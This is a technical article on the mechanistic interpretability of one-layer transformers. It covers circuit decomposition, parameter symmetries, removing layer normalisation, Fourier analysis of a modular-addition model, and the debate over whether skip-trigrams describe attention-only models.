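# Separating the linear and non-linear parts of one-layer transformers

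## The parts of a one-layer transformer and which of them are linear

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and scores every token that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers with dozens of layers. A one-layer transformer has a single attention layer, in which each position in the sequence takes in information from other positions. It usually also has one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units (neurons) that works on each position separately. Models this small have little practical use, but researchers study them because a person can hope to account for every weight, which nobody can do for a commercial model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights.

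Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and a single matrix can replace any sequence of consecutive matrix multiplications. Non-linear steps interrupt these sequences at a few points. A natural way to analyze such a model is to multiply together the matrices between non-linear steps, interpret the results, and then work out what the non-linear steps contribute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, set out this approach for small language models. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a transformer that computes the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113.

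### From the input to the logits

The adding model receives three tokens, "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by P = 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. It has about 227,000 weights, and its whole computation can be written in a few equations.

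Each token enters as a one-hot vector $t_i$, which has a single 1 that marks the token present and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ picks out one column of that matrix, a list of 128 numbers. The model adds a learned vector $p_i$ that marks the position (0, 1 or 2):

$$x_i = W_E\,t_i + p_i$$

The vector at each position is the initial value of the residual stream, which is a running sum. Every later component takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

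Four attention heads then bring information to the "=" position, where the answer has to appear. Head $j$ has a query matrix $W_Q^j$ and a key matrix $W_K^j$, each of which shrinks a vector of 128 numbers to 32. The dot product of the query from "=" with the key from position $i$ is a score $s_i^j$. The softmax function turns the three scores into an attention pattern, three positive weights that sum to one:

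$$s_i^j = (W_Q^j x_2)^\top (W_K^j x_i), \qquad A_i^j = \frac{e^{s_i^j}}{e^{s_0^j}+e^{s_1^j}+e^{s_2^j}}$$

The head uses these weights to average the three residual-stream vectors. A value matrix $W_V^j$ shrinks the average to 32 numbers, an output matrix $W_O^j$ expands it to 128 again, and the model adds the results of all four heads to the stream at "=":

$$x' = x_2 + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j \sum_i A_i^j\, x_i$$

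Next comes the MLP with its 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream plus a constant, its pre-activation, and applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

$$z = W_{in}\,x' + b_{in}, \qquad n = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

A matrix $W_{out}$ carries the 512 activations back to the stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer:

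$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(x' + W_{out}\,n + b_{out})$$

The model outputs the answer with the highest logit. Nanda and colleagues list the biases $b_{in}$ and $b_{out}$ among the parameters but leave them out of their equations. Most transformers also divide the attention scores by the square root of the head size, a constant that $W_Q$ can absorb.

### Linear, affine and bilinear steps

A map $f$ is linear if $f(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha f(u) + \beta f(v)$ for all vectors $u$, $v$ and numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$. Every linear map between lists of numbers is multiplication by some matrix. An affine map is a linear map plus a fixed vector, as in $f(u) = Mu + b$. A bilinear map, such as $u^\top M v$, takes two vectors and is linear in each when the other is held fixed. Doubling both inputs quadruples the output, so the map is not linear in the two together.

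By these definitions, the embedding, the value and output matrices of the heads, both MLP matrices and the unembedding are all linear or affine. The residual stream is also linear, since components only add to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear stream is unusual, because the residual networks common in image recognition apply an activation function on the stream or whenever a layer reads from it. The attention score is bilinear in the vector at "=" and the vector at position $i$.

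That leaves three essential non-linearities in a transformer. Softmax takes exponentials and divides by their sum. The activation function, here ReLU, replaces negative inputs with zero. Layer normalisation divides each residual-stream vector by a measure of its size before the vector enters a component. The adding model has no layer normalisation, but language models nearly always have some form of it.

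Each attention head also multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the tokens. Even if raw scores replaced the softmax, the head would still compute a polynomial of its inputs, not a linear function. It becomes linear only when the researcher records the attention pattern and holds it fixed, as Elhage and colleagues do throughout their work on language models.

### The matrices that collapse

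In the equations above, $W_O$ directly multiplies $W_V$, so Elhage and colleagues drop the value vectors and describe a head by two separate things: an attention pattern, which mixes positions, and the combined matrix $W_O W_V$, which acts on the vector at each position in the same way. They can drop the queries and keys too, since the score $(W_Q x_2)^\top(W_K x_i)$ equals $x_2^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_i$. This form is meant for understanding the model and is less efficient to run. For one head of the adding model, $W_O$ and $W_V$ hold 8,192 numbers in total, while their product has 16,384.

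$W_O W_V$ is a 128 by 128 matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can take, is at most 32. This is because $W_V$ reduces each input to 32 numbers before $W_O$ maps them back to 128.

One can extend these products outwards until both ends mean something to a reader. With the embedding on both sides, $W_Q^\top W_K$ becomes the QK circuit, a table that scores how strongly one token attends to another. The OV circuit, built around $W_O W_V$, gives what a token contributes once a head attends to it. In a model without an MLP it ends at the logits. In a model with one, the contribution also goes to the neurons, and substituting the equation for $x'$ into the pre-activations shows how:

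$$z = W_{in}\,x_2 + b_{in} + \sum_j \sum_i A_i^j\,\big(W_{in} W_O^j W_V^j\big)\,x_i$$

So with the attention weights held fixed, the input to every neuron is an affine function of the tokens. The table below lists the combined matrices for the adding model. It omits the "=" token, whose embedding is one extra column.

| Combined matrix | Shape | Highest possible rank | What it relates |
|---|---|---|---|
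| $W_O W_V$ (one per head) | 128 × 128 | 32 | stream at the source to stream at the destination |
| $W_Q^\top W_K$ (one per head) | 128 × 128 | 32 | two stream vectors to a score |
| $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ | 113 × 113 | 32 | two tokens to a score |
| $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ | 113 × 113 | 32 | attended token to logits |
| $W_{in} W_O W_V W_E$ | 512 × 113 | 32 | attended token to pre-activations |
| $W_U W_E$ | 113 × 113 | 113 | token directly to logits |
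| $W_L = W_U W_{out}$ | 113 × 512 | 113 | neuron activations to logits |

The product $W_U W_E$ is the direct path from a token to the logits at its own position, bypassing every attention head and neuron. In a language model, it can only represent which token tends to follow which. In the adding model, the last token is always "=", so the direct path adds the same list of numbers to the logits whatever a and b are.

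The last row, the neuron-logit map $W_L$, comes from multiplying out the final equation:

$$\text{logits} = W_L\,n + W_U\,x' + W_U\,b_{out}$$

Nanda and colleagues keep only the first term. They drop $W_U x'$, the part of the stream that skips the MLP, because setting it to zero did not change accuracy and raised the loss (the quantity that training minimises) only from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $9.12 \cdot 10^{-7}$. They concede that this nearly fourfold increase sounds large, but the starting loss is so small that the increase hardly affects the model's answers. The connection that skips the attention heads cannot be dropped in the same way, since removing it raised the loss to 19.1, far worse than random guessing.

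### Why researchers multiply heads out and take neurons one at a time

The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ in a trained head are not unique. Take any invertible 32 by 32 matrix $G$ and replace $W_V$ by $G W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O G^{-1}$. Then

$$(W_O G^{-1})(G W_V) = W_O W_V$$

and the model gives the same outputs as before on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out this replacement along with a matching one for queries and keys. In the version that *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives, any invertible matrix applied to the queries cancels against its inverse transpose applied to the keys.

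According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), two multi-head attention layers that compute the same function differ only by these replacements and the order of their heads, outside a negligible set of exceptional weights. The adding model's four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, and each head has two invertible matrices that can be chosen freely. These eight matrices have 8,192 entries in total, so in effect one eighth of the 65,536 attention weights can be chosen without affecting the output.

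The fifth entry of a value vector therefore has no meaning of its own, since some $G$ would mix it with the other 31. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis, and it is true of value vectors, queries and keys. It is also true of the residual stream, which one can rotate by rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$ do not change with $G$, so measurements computed from them don't either. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) charts the connections between components in seven language models with a coefficient that stays the same when one rotates a head's internal space.

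The same isn't possible for neurons, because ReLU sits between $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$. If two neurons have pre-activations 1 and −1, adding them before ReLU gives 0, but adding them after ReLU gives 1, so a mixture of neurons on one side of ReLU has no equivalent on the other. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) proves the general statement, which it credits to Godfrey and colleagues. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $z$, with $A$ and $B$ invertible, then $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector and multiplies each by a positive number.

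To prove this, let $z$ be a vector whose only non-zero entry is −1. The right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be too, which means the corresponding column of $A$ has no negative entries. On inputs without negative entries, ReLU therefore changes nothing on either side, so $A = B$. Now suppose some row of $A$ had two positive entries, $p$ and $q$. Let the input be $-q$ in the place that $p$ multiplies, $p$ in the place that $q$ multiplies, and zero elsewhere. The two contributions cancel before ReLU, so the left-hand side is zero in that row. On the right-hand side, ReLU sets the negative input to zero before the multiplication, leaving $pq$. This is a contradiction, so each row has at most one positive entry.

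To rescale a single neuron, we multiply its input weights and bias by some $\alpha > 0$ and divide its output weights by $\alpha$ (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). This leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is common in language models, lack this property, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a layer with GELU only permits reordering. The adding model's 512 neurons have 512 free scale factors in total, while the value and output matrices of one head have 1,024 free numbers.

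*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a neuron with a vector output. The difference is that a neuron can be changed only by rescaling if the network's function is to stay the same, while a head can be changed by any invertible map. The paper warns that nobody has proven these are the only such changes possible in deep networks with softmax attention.

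Neuron 7 computes the same thing, up to scale and numbering, in every equivalent copy of the model, whereas the meaning of entry 7 of a value vector can change from copy to copy. This is the reason for treating heads as matrix products and neurons individually. It is also the reason for using $W_L$ instead of $W_{out}$, because the columns of $W_L$ correspond to neurons and its rows to answers, without the 128 arbitrary coordinates in between. Even in a meaningful coordinate system, neurons can be hard to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding neurons with a clear meaning in their language models.

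### Folding biases and layer normalisation into the weights

A map with a bias is affine, but it becomes linear if we give every vector an extra entry that always equals 1 and store the bias as an extra column of the matrix. Because the attention weights sum to one, a bias on the value vectors passes through the average unchanged and adds the same constant vector to the stream at every position. A bias on the keys shifts all scores from a given position equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. A bias on the queries does matter, because its product with the keys differs from token to token. The bias $b_{in}$ also has to stay where it is, because it sets where each neuron's ReLU bends.

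Layer normalisation takes more work. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear: it is multiplication by $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear too, with the diagonal matrix $D_\gamma$. If the next step is an affine map with matrix $W$ and bias $b$, the whole becomes

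$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(W D_\gamma C\big)\,x + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

The bracketed terms are a new fixed matrix and a new fixed bias. The only non-linear part left is the factor $1/\sigma(x)$, a single number per position. Batch normalisation has no such factor after training, because it then uses fixed estimates of the mean and spread. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) makes the same division for computational efficiency. It folds the centring into earlier layers, leaving RMSNorm, which only rescales and must still be computed for every input.

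Elhage and colleagues treat the leftover factor as a variable weight on all the paths that pass through one normalisation, and accept that this makes paths through different normalisations hard to compare. In a one-layer model, they avoid part of this problem by normalising the embedding matrix once, in advance. This works because their models add position information to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so the first normalisation is applied only to token embeddings.

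Treating the factor as a constant gives the wrong estimate of a head's effect, because $\sigma(x)$ depends on everything in the stream and removing one head rescales the contributions of all the others. This matters even at the last normalisation, before the unembedding, where the factor changes how confident the model is but, apart from a constant bias, not which answer ranks first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error at this step in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. For each head, the paper compared the actual change in the correct token's logit when the head's output was subtracted from the final stream with the usual estimate, which keeps the old $\sigma$. The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent, so the linear approximation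 of the last step is rough for a model of this size.

### Removing layer normalisation from trained models

One way to avoid the non-linearity of layer normalisation is to remove it. The adding model never had it, but developers of large models rely on it to keep training stable, so Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 after training. They replaced $\sigma(x)$ with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement, because it could not recover if they replaced all of them at once. An additional penalty kept the size of the residual stream similar across positions. Every normalisation became an affine map that could be folded into the weights.

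Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the staged procedure with a gradual one. A single dial $g$ moves from 1 to 0 during training. For RMSNorm, with $r(x)$ the size of the vector, each layer computes

$$g\,\frac{x}{r(x)} \odot \gamma + (1-g)\,c\,x \odot \tilde{\gamma}$$

with a fixed number $c$ and learned scales $\tilde\gamma$. At $g = 0$ only a constant rescaling is left, and the next matrix absorbs it. The losses of the two methods on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, are close to one another and to those of models that received the same amount of further training with normalisation in place:

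| GPT-2 size | Normalisation kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also replaced normalisations with affine maps, in a GPT-2-scale model that uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can set weights exactly to zero. Replacing all 25 normalisations raised the loss by 0.0087. Folding the affine maps into neighbouring layers then changed no logit by more than $6.58 \cdot 10^{-5}$, about what one would expect from rounding.

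The gain for interpretation is limited. In Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, the 49 per cent error fell to exactly zero because the path from the stream to the logits is now affine. But a technique that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two prompts became no more accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from the other non-linearities. The altered models also became overconfident. Three neurons in GPT-2 Medium that had regulated confidence lost all measurable influence, which makes sense if they had worked by changing $\sigma$. On The Pile, a more varied text collection, the largest model's average loss rose to 130 because it was confidently wrong on a handful of sequences. Findings about the altered model therefore may not apply to the original.

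Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the last normalisation is the hardest to remove. It keeps the length of the final stream vector from affecting the logits. Without it, once the model ranks the right answer first, lengthening the vector lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the logits. An explicit penalty on the vector's length largely stopped this. Their from-scratch training experiments cover only models of up to 30 million parameters, and they leave open how such models handle extreme activations.

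### Waves on the residues modulo P

For the adding model one more piece of algebra is needed, a change of coordinates on the 113 numbers themselves. The one-hot vectors treat these numbers as unrelated labels. For addition with wrap-around it is more useful to place them on a circle and describe functions on them by waves. Write

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

so that $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ run through exactly $k$ full cycles as a goes from 0 to 113 and arrives back at the start. Every function $f$ on the numbers 0 to 112 is a sum of such waves:

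$$f(a) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\big(\alpha_k\cos(w_k a) + \beta_k\sin(w_k a)\big)$$

One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 functions, as many as there are numbers. The sum stops at 56 because frequency $113-k$ gives the same cosine as frequency $k$ and the same sine with its sign reversed. The waves are orthogonal (the dot product of any two different ones is zero), so each coefficient comes from an average, for instance $\alpha_k = \tfrac{2}{113}\sum_a f(a)\cos(w_k a)$. The change of coordinates loses no information, and the squared size of $f$ is the sum of the contributions from each frequency.

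What recommends this basis is its behaviour under addition. For a fixed number $s$,

$$\cos(w_k(a+s)) = \cos(w_k s)\cos(w_k a) - \sin(w_k s)\sin(w_k a)$$

and a similar formula holds for the sine. Adding $s$ to every number rotates each cosine and sine pair by the angle $w_k s$ and never mixes one frequency with another.

A function is sparse in the Fourier basis if a few frequencies account for nearly all of its norm. A single cosine is as sparse as possible. The function that equals 1 at $a = 0$ and 0 elsewhere is at the other extreme, because it equals $\tfrac{1}{113}\big(1 + 2\sum_k \cos(w_k a)\big)$ and so uses every frequency equally. If a model had memorised a separate response to each number, its responses would tend to look like this second function.

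The same idea applies to a matrix with one column per number, such as $W_E$. Each of its 128 rows is a function of $a$. Researchers expand every row in waves and compute, for each wave, the overall size of its 128 coefficients. If only a few waves have a non-negligible size, the matrix is sparse in the Fourier basis, and the embedding of a number is well approximated by a linear combination of a few cosines and sines of that number. Nanda and colleagues found this sparsity in the adding model, where 6 of the 56 frequencies account for nearly all of $W_E$. For $W_L$, which has one row per answer, they apply the expansion along the answers.

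Quantities that depend on both inputs, such as a neuron's activation or a logit, need a basis in two variables. Each member of this basis is the product of a wave (or constant) in a and a wave (or constant) in b. There are 12,769 members, as many as there are pairs of inputs. The waves of the sum that the model has to compute are simple in this basis. Substituting b for $s$ in the addition formula above shows that $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ combines just two members: it is the product of the cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ minus the product of their sines.

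## An attention-only language model rewritten as tables of tokens

Elhage and colleagues worked out the method on language models that have attention heads but no MLP, so the only non-linear steps are the softmax and the rescaling in layer normalisation. They call the missing MLP a major weakness of their work. A typical model of this kind has 12 heads of size 64, a residual stream of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens.

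### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

To predict the token that follows position $n$, a one-layer model of this kind embeds the tokens, adds the output of every head to the stream, and applies the unembedding. With $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ of head $h$, the computation is

$$\text{logits}_n = W_U\Big(W_E\,t_n + \sum_h \sum_{i \le n} A^h_{n,i}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_i\Big)$$

where $A^h_{n,i}$ is the weight with which position $n$ reads from position $i$. Multiplying out the bracket gives

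$$\text{logits}_n = W_U W_E\,t_n + \sum_h \sum_{i \le n} A^h_{n,i}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\,t_i$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. The original formula is a product with one factor per layer, and the new one is a sum with one term per route from the input to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 such terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. For a whole text at once, they write the same sum as

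$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

In each term, the matrix to the left of $\otimes$ mixes positions and the matrix to the right acts on the vector at each position. The direct path has the identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ on the left, so it moves nothing between positions.

Because each $t_i$ is one-hot, the model's prediction is a column from the direct-path table plus, for each head, a weighted average of columns from that head's OV circuit. Without any heads, the direct path could at best approximate the log-probability of each token given the previous token. When heads are present, the direct path tends to store the pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

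### Freezing the attention patterns

The weights $A^h_{n,i}$ are the only part of the formula that is not a fixed matrix. To isolate them, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. They record every attention pattern on the first run, then use the recorded patterns on the second instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the one-hot tokens.

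This linear function applies to only one text, because the attention patterns change with the text. The score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions, but the softmax divides by a sum over every visible token. Suppose "keep" has a score of 2 and nine other tokens each have a score of 0. The weight on "keep" is then $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 45 per cent. If we replace one of the nine with a token whose score is 4, the weight on "keep" falls to 11 per cent, although its score has not changed. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the weight on a token depends on the other tokens. They add that once the weight is fixed, the token's effect on the logits depends on that token alone.

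These models add position information only to the queries and keys, so the OV circuits contain none. Because the position vectors are sinusoidal, shifting one by a fixed number of places rotates it, as with the waves on the residues modulo 113. The query and key matrices can apply a matching rotation to favour a given distance between tokens. A few heads in the trained models work mainly this way, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it.

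### Skip-trigrams

A large entry in a head's QK circuit means that the current token attends to a particular earlier token. A large entry in its OV circuit means that attending to that earlier token raises the logit of a particular next token. Together, the two entries form a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens with a gap after the first. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model (the direct path, which covers pairs of neighbouring tokens) and several skip-trigram models, one for each head.

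Most of the large entries they found do some form of copying. A head attends to an earlier token and raises that token's logit, but only where the current token makes it a plausible continuation. Some entries reflect how the tokeniser splits text. "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph, so some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Another skip-trigram, "Israel … K" followed by "nes", begins to spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

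A single head cannot represent an arbitrary set of skip-trigrams. Its effect is roughly a product,

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the present token and $c$ the candidate for the next one. The first factor comes from the attention pattern and the second from the OV circuit, and no factor contains $b$ and $c$ together. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With invented numbers, suppose that the OV circuit gives "keep" an entry of 5 for "mind" and 3 for "bay":

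| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The ratio between the two columns is 5 to 3 for every current token, so this head wrongly favours "mind" after "at". The direct path can compensate by lowering "mind" after "at", but it does so even in texts without "keep".

Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and often found them in their models. They suspect that the trade still benefits the model overall, but they did not measure how much the bugs increase the loss. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes changing the architecture to remove the cause. Its "hyper-attention" adds terms that depend on three tokens jointly, so a head could favour "keep the deadline in mind" without also favouring "keep the deadline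 in bay".

### The size of the tables and a test for copying

Each expanded OV circuit has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. With 12 OV circuits, 12 QK circuits and the direct path, the model becomes 25 tables with more than 60 billion entries in total. Nearly all of these entries are redundant. An OV circuit has rank at most 64, so two factors with 6.4 million numbers in total determine it.

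These tables are too large to read, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize whether a head copies. If $M$ is the OV circuit and $Mv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ real and positive, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. For example, $v$ might represent a set of plural words that make one another more likely. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many are complex, so a large excess of positive eigenvalues suggests copying.

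Computing the eigenvalues takes little compute. Since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, one can use the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ instead of the full table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copy to a significant degree, which matches what Elhage and colleagues saw in the largest entries.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that every token raises its own logit. For a vocabulary of two tokens, take

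$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but the first column shows that the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues know of this problem and tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but found none fully reliable.

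It is also unclear where copying ends. Researchers have seen heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, not the words themselves. A skip-trigram needs only one dimension of an OV circuit, while copying large chunks of information needs many. In a 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers checked whether the attention patterns they studied in real language models fell into these two groups, and found a continuous spectrum instead.

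Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They think the algorithm is no longer mysterious, although the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### Four strings that no set of skip-trigrams can handle

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in 2023. He had read the description of the model as bigrams and skip-trigrams as a mathematical equivalence, and showed that no such equivalence holds. His example is a language with four strings:

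ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The model receives the first three characters and must predict the fourth. The answer is T if A comes with C or B comes with D, and F otherwise. Knowing only one of the first three characters leaves T and F equally likely.

Suppose that the logits come only from skip-trigrams and the direct path. The present token is always Q, so the logit of T minus the logit of F has the form $c + u(\text{first}) + v(\text{second})$, where $c$ is a constant. The four strings require

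$$c+u(A)+v(C) > 0, \qquad c+u(B)+v(D) > 0$$

$$c+u(A)+v(D) < 0, \qquad c+u(B)+v(C) < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line shows that $2c+u(A)+u(B)+v(C)+v(D)$ is positive, but adding the two in the bottom line shows that it is negative. So no choice of numbers satisfies all four inequalities, however many skip-trigrams the model has.

Two attention heads can nevertheless solve the task in a single layer. One of them, which we can call the A head, supplies the answer when the string begins with A, and the B head supplies it when the string begins with B. Shlegeris gives their scores from Q, and what each writes to the logits, as follows:

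| Token attended to | A head: score | A head: writes | B head: score | B head: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On "ACQ", the A head's scores for A and Q are so low that almost all its attention goes to C, and it writes T. The B head puts all its attention on A and writes nothing, so the answer is T. On "ADQ", the B head again writes nothing, while the A head attends to D and writes F.

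If the string begins with B, the heads swap roles. On "BCQ" and "BDQ", the A head attends to B and writes nothing. The B head attends to C in "BCQ" and writes F, and it attends to D in "BDQ" and writes T. All four answers are correct. Less extreme scores would also work, since replacing 100,000 with 10 would misdirect less than 0.01 per cent of the attention.

The A head has the entries for a skip-trigram "C … Q" followed by T, and B turns it off. B has no direct effect on the logits in this head and works only by taking attention away from C. No list of skip-trigrams contains this interaction between two earlier tokens. Adding longer patterns does not restore the equivalence. According to Shlegeris, for any fixed length $n$, a one-layer attention-only model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that patterns of $n$ tokens cannot.

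He also concluded that an entry in the tables can't be understood without looking at the others. The A head's score of 0 for C, for example, can be interpreted only alongside its score of 100,000 for B. He imagines a language model with a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. The head could attend strongly to Python keywords but output nothing from them, which would switch off its noun patterns in program code. Someone who read only its largest skip-trigrams would miss this.

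Shlegeris did not show that a trained language model contains such a head. Participants in a research programme had compared trained models with the skip-trigram description, and he summarised their findings by saying that the description fits "somewhat but not excellently".

### Olah's reply and the role of the data

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, accepted the example. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He still regards skip-trigrams as the right unit. He compares them to proteins, which have affinities for binding to one another. A protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity, but biologists still use affinities to describe proteins. He also explained that "independent" in the paper refers to the heads, which add to the logits separately, and not to the skip-trigrams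 within one head.

The two agree on the mathematics. The QK and OV circuits, together with the softmax rule, determine what the model does with any string, including strings that were not in its training data. A list of skip-trigrams alone is not enough to determine this, because it omits the softmax denominator.

Shlegeris and Olah disagree about how much an explanation may rely on data. Shlegeris doubts that anyone will understand models without reference to the inputs they normally receive, because their internals depend so closely on facts about those inputs. Olah readily uses data as an aid, as a programmer watches a program run to understand its code. But he wants to know whether a model will be safe on unfamiliar inputs, and an explanation that holds only for familiar inputs may not tell him. In the protein analogy, a table of affinities can be used to predict what happens in any mixture,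 while a list of which proteins block which in practice holds only for the mixtures already observed.

Olah described once studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He developed a promising account, but it failed when he returned to the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were mostly doing other things. He also conceded that some judgements need data. For example, the tables contain "keep … in bay" in the same way as "keep … in mind", and recognising the first as a bug requires knowledge of English.

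Later evidence from Anthropic supports Shlegeris on the reading of single entries. The 2026 note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies out a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 numbers. The model has an MLP but also a direct path from tokens to logits. In the column for the token "IN", the largest entry on that path is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the entry can only make the model's predictions worse.

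This is probably because the table is compressed through 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each of its 16.8 million entries separately, and some become large as a side effect of others. Multiplying out every path in the model turns 2.9 million weights into about 331 million.

To find the entries that matter, the note estimates how much each one changes the model's output over about 537 million tokens of text. By this measure, the top entries for "IN" are plausible continuations in capitals, such as the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models), and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. An entry's size is sometimes a good guide, as the largest entries for a unit that responds to Chinese text did correspond to pieces of Chinese characters, but one cannot tell from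 the table alone when to rely on it. Olah's concern also applies to the ranking by effect, because deleting an entry that matters little on ordinary text could still have a large effect on unusual text.

### Competition between heads in trained models

Small trained models show how heads can use this competition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah studied a model trained on many skip-trigrams that all begin with the same token, as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" do. A single head that attends to the shared token cannot distinguish the endings, but two heads can represent a large number of such patterns with no loss.

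One head attends to the current token and predicts the ending that would be right if the shared token, "keep", had appeared earlier. It raises "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". If "keep" did appear earlier, the other head attends to it and writes nothing, which leaves the prediction unchanged. If not, that head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the prediction, which cancels it. Together the two heads never boost "keep … in bay", so a one-layer model can avoid the bugs even though a single head that copies information from "keep" cannot.

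The skip-trigram tables would represent this mechanism poorly, because "keep" has no effect on the logits in either head. The two roles are also less cleanly separated in trained models, where Conerly, Jermyn and Olah report that each head handles some of the skip-trigrams and so performs both roles.

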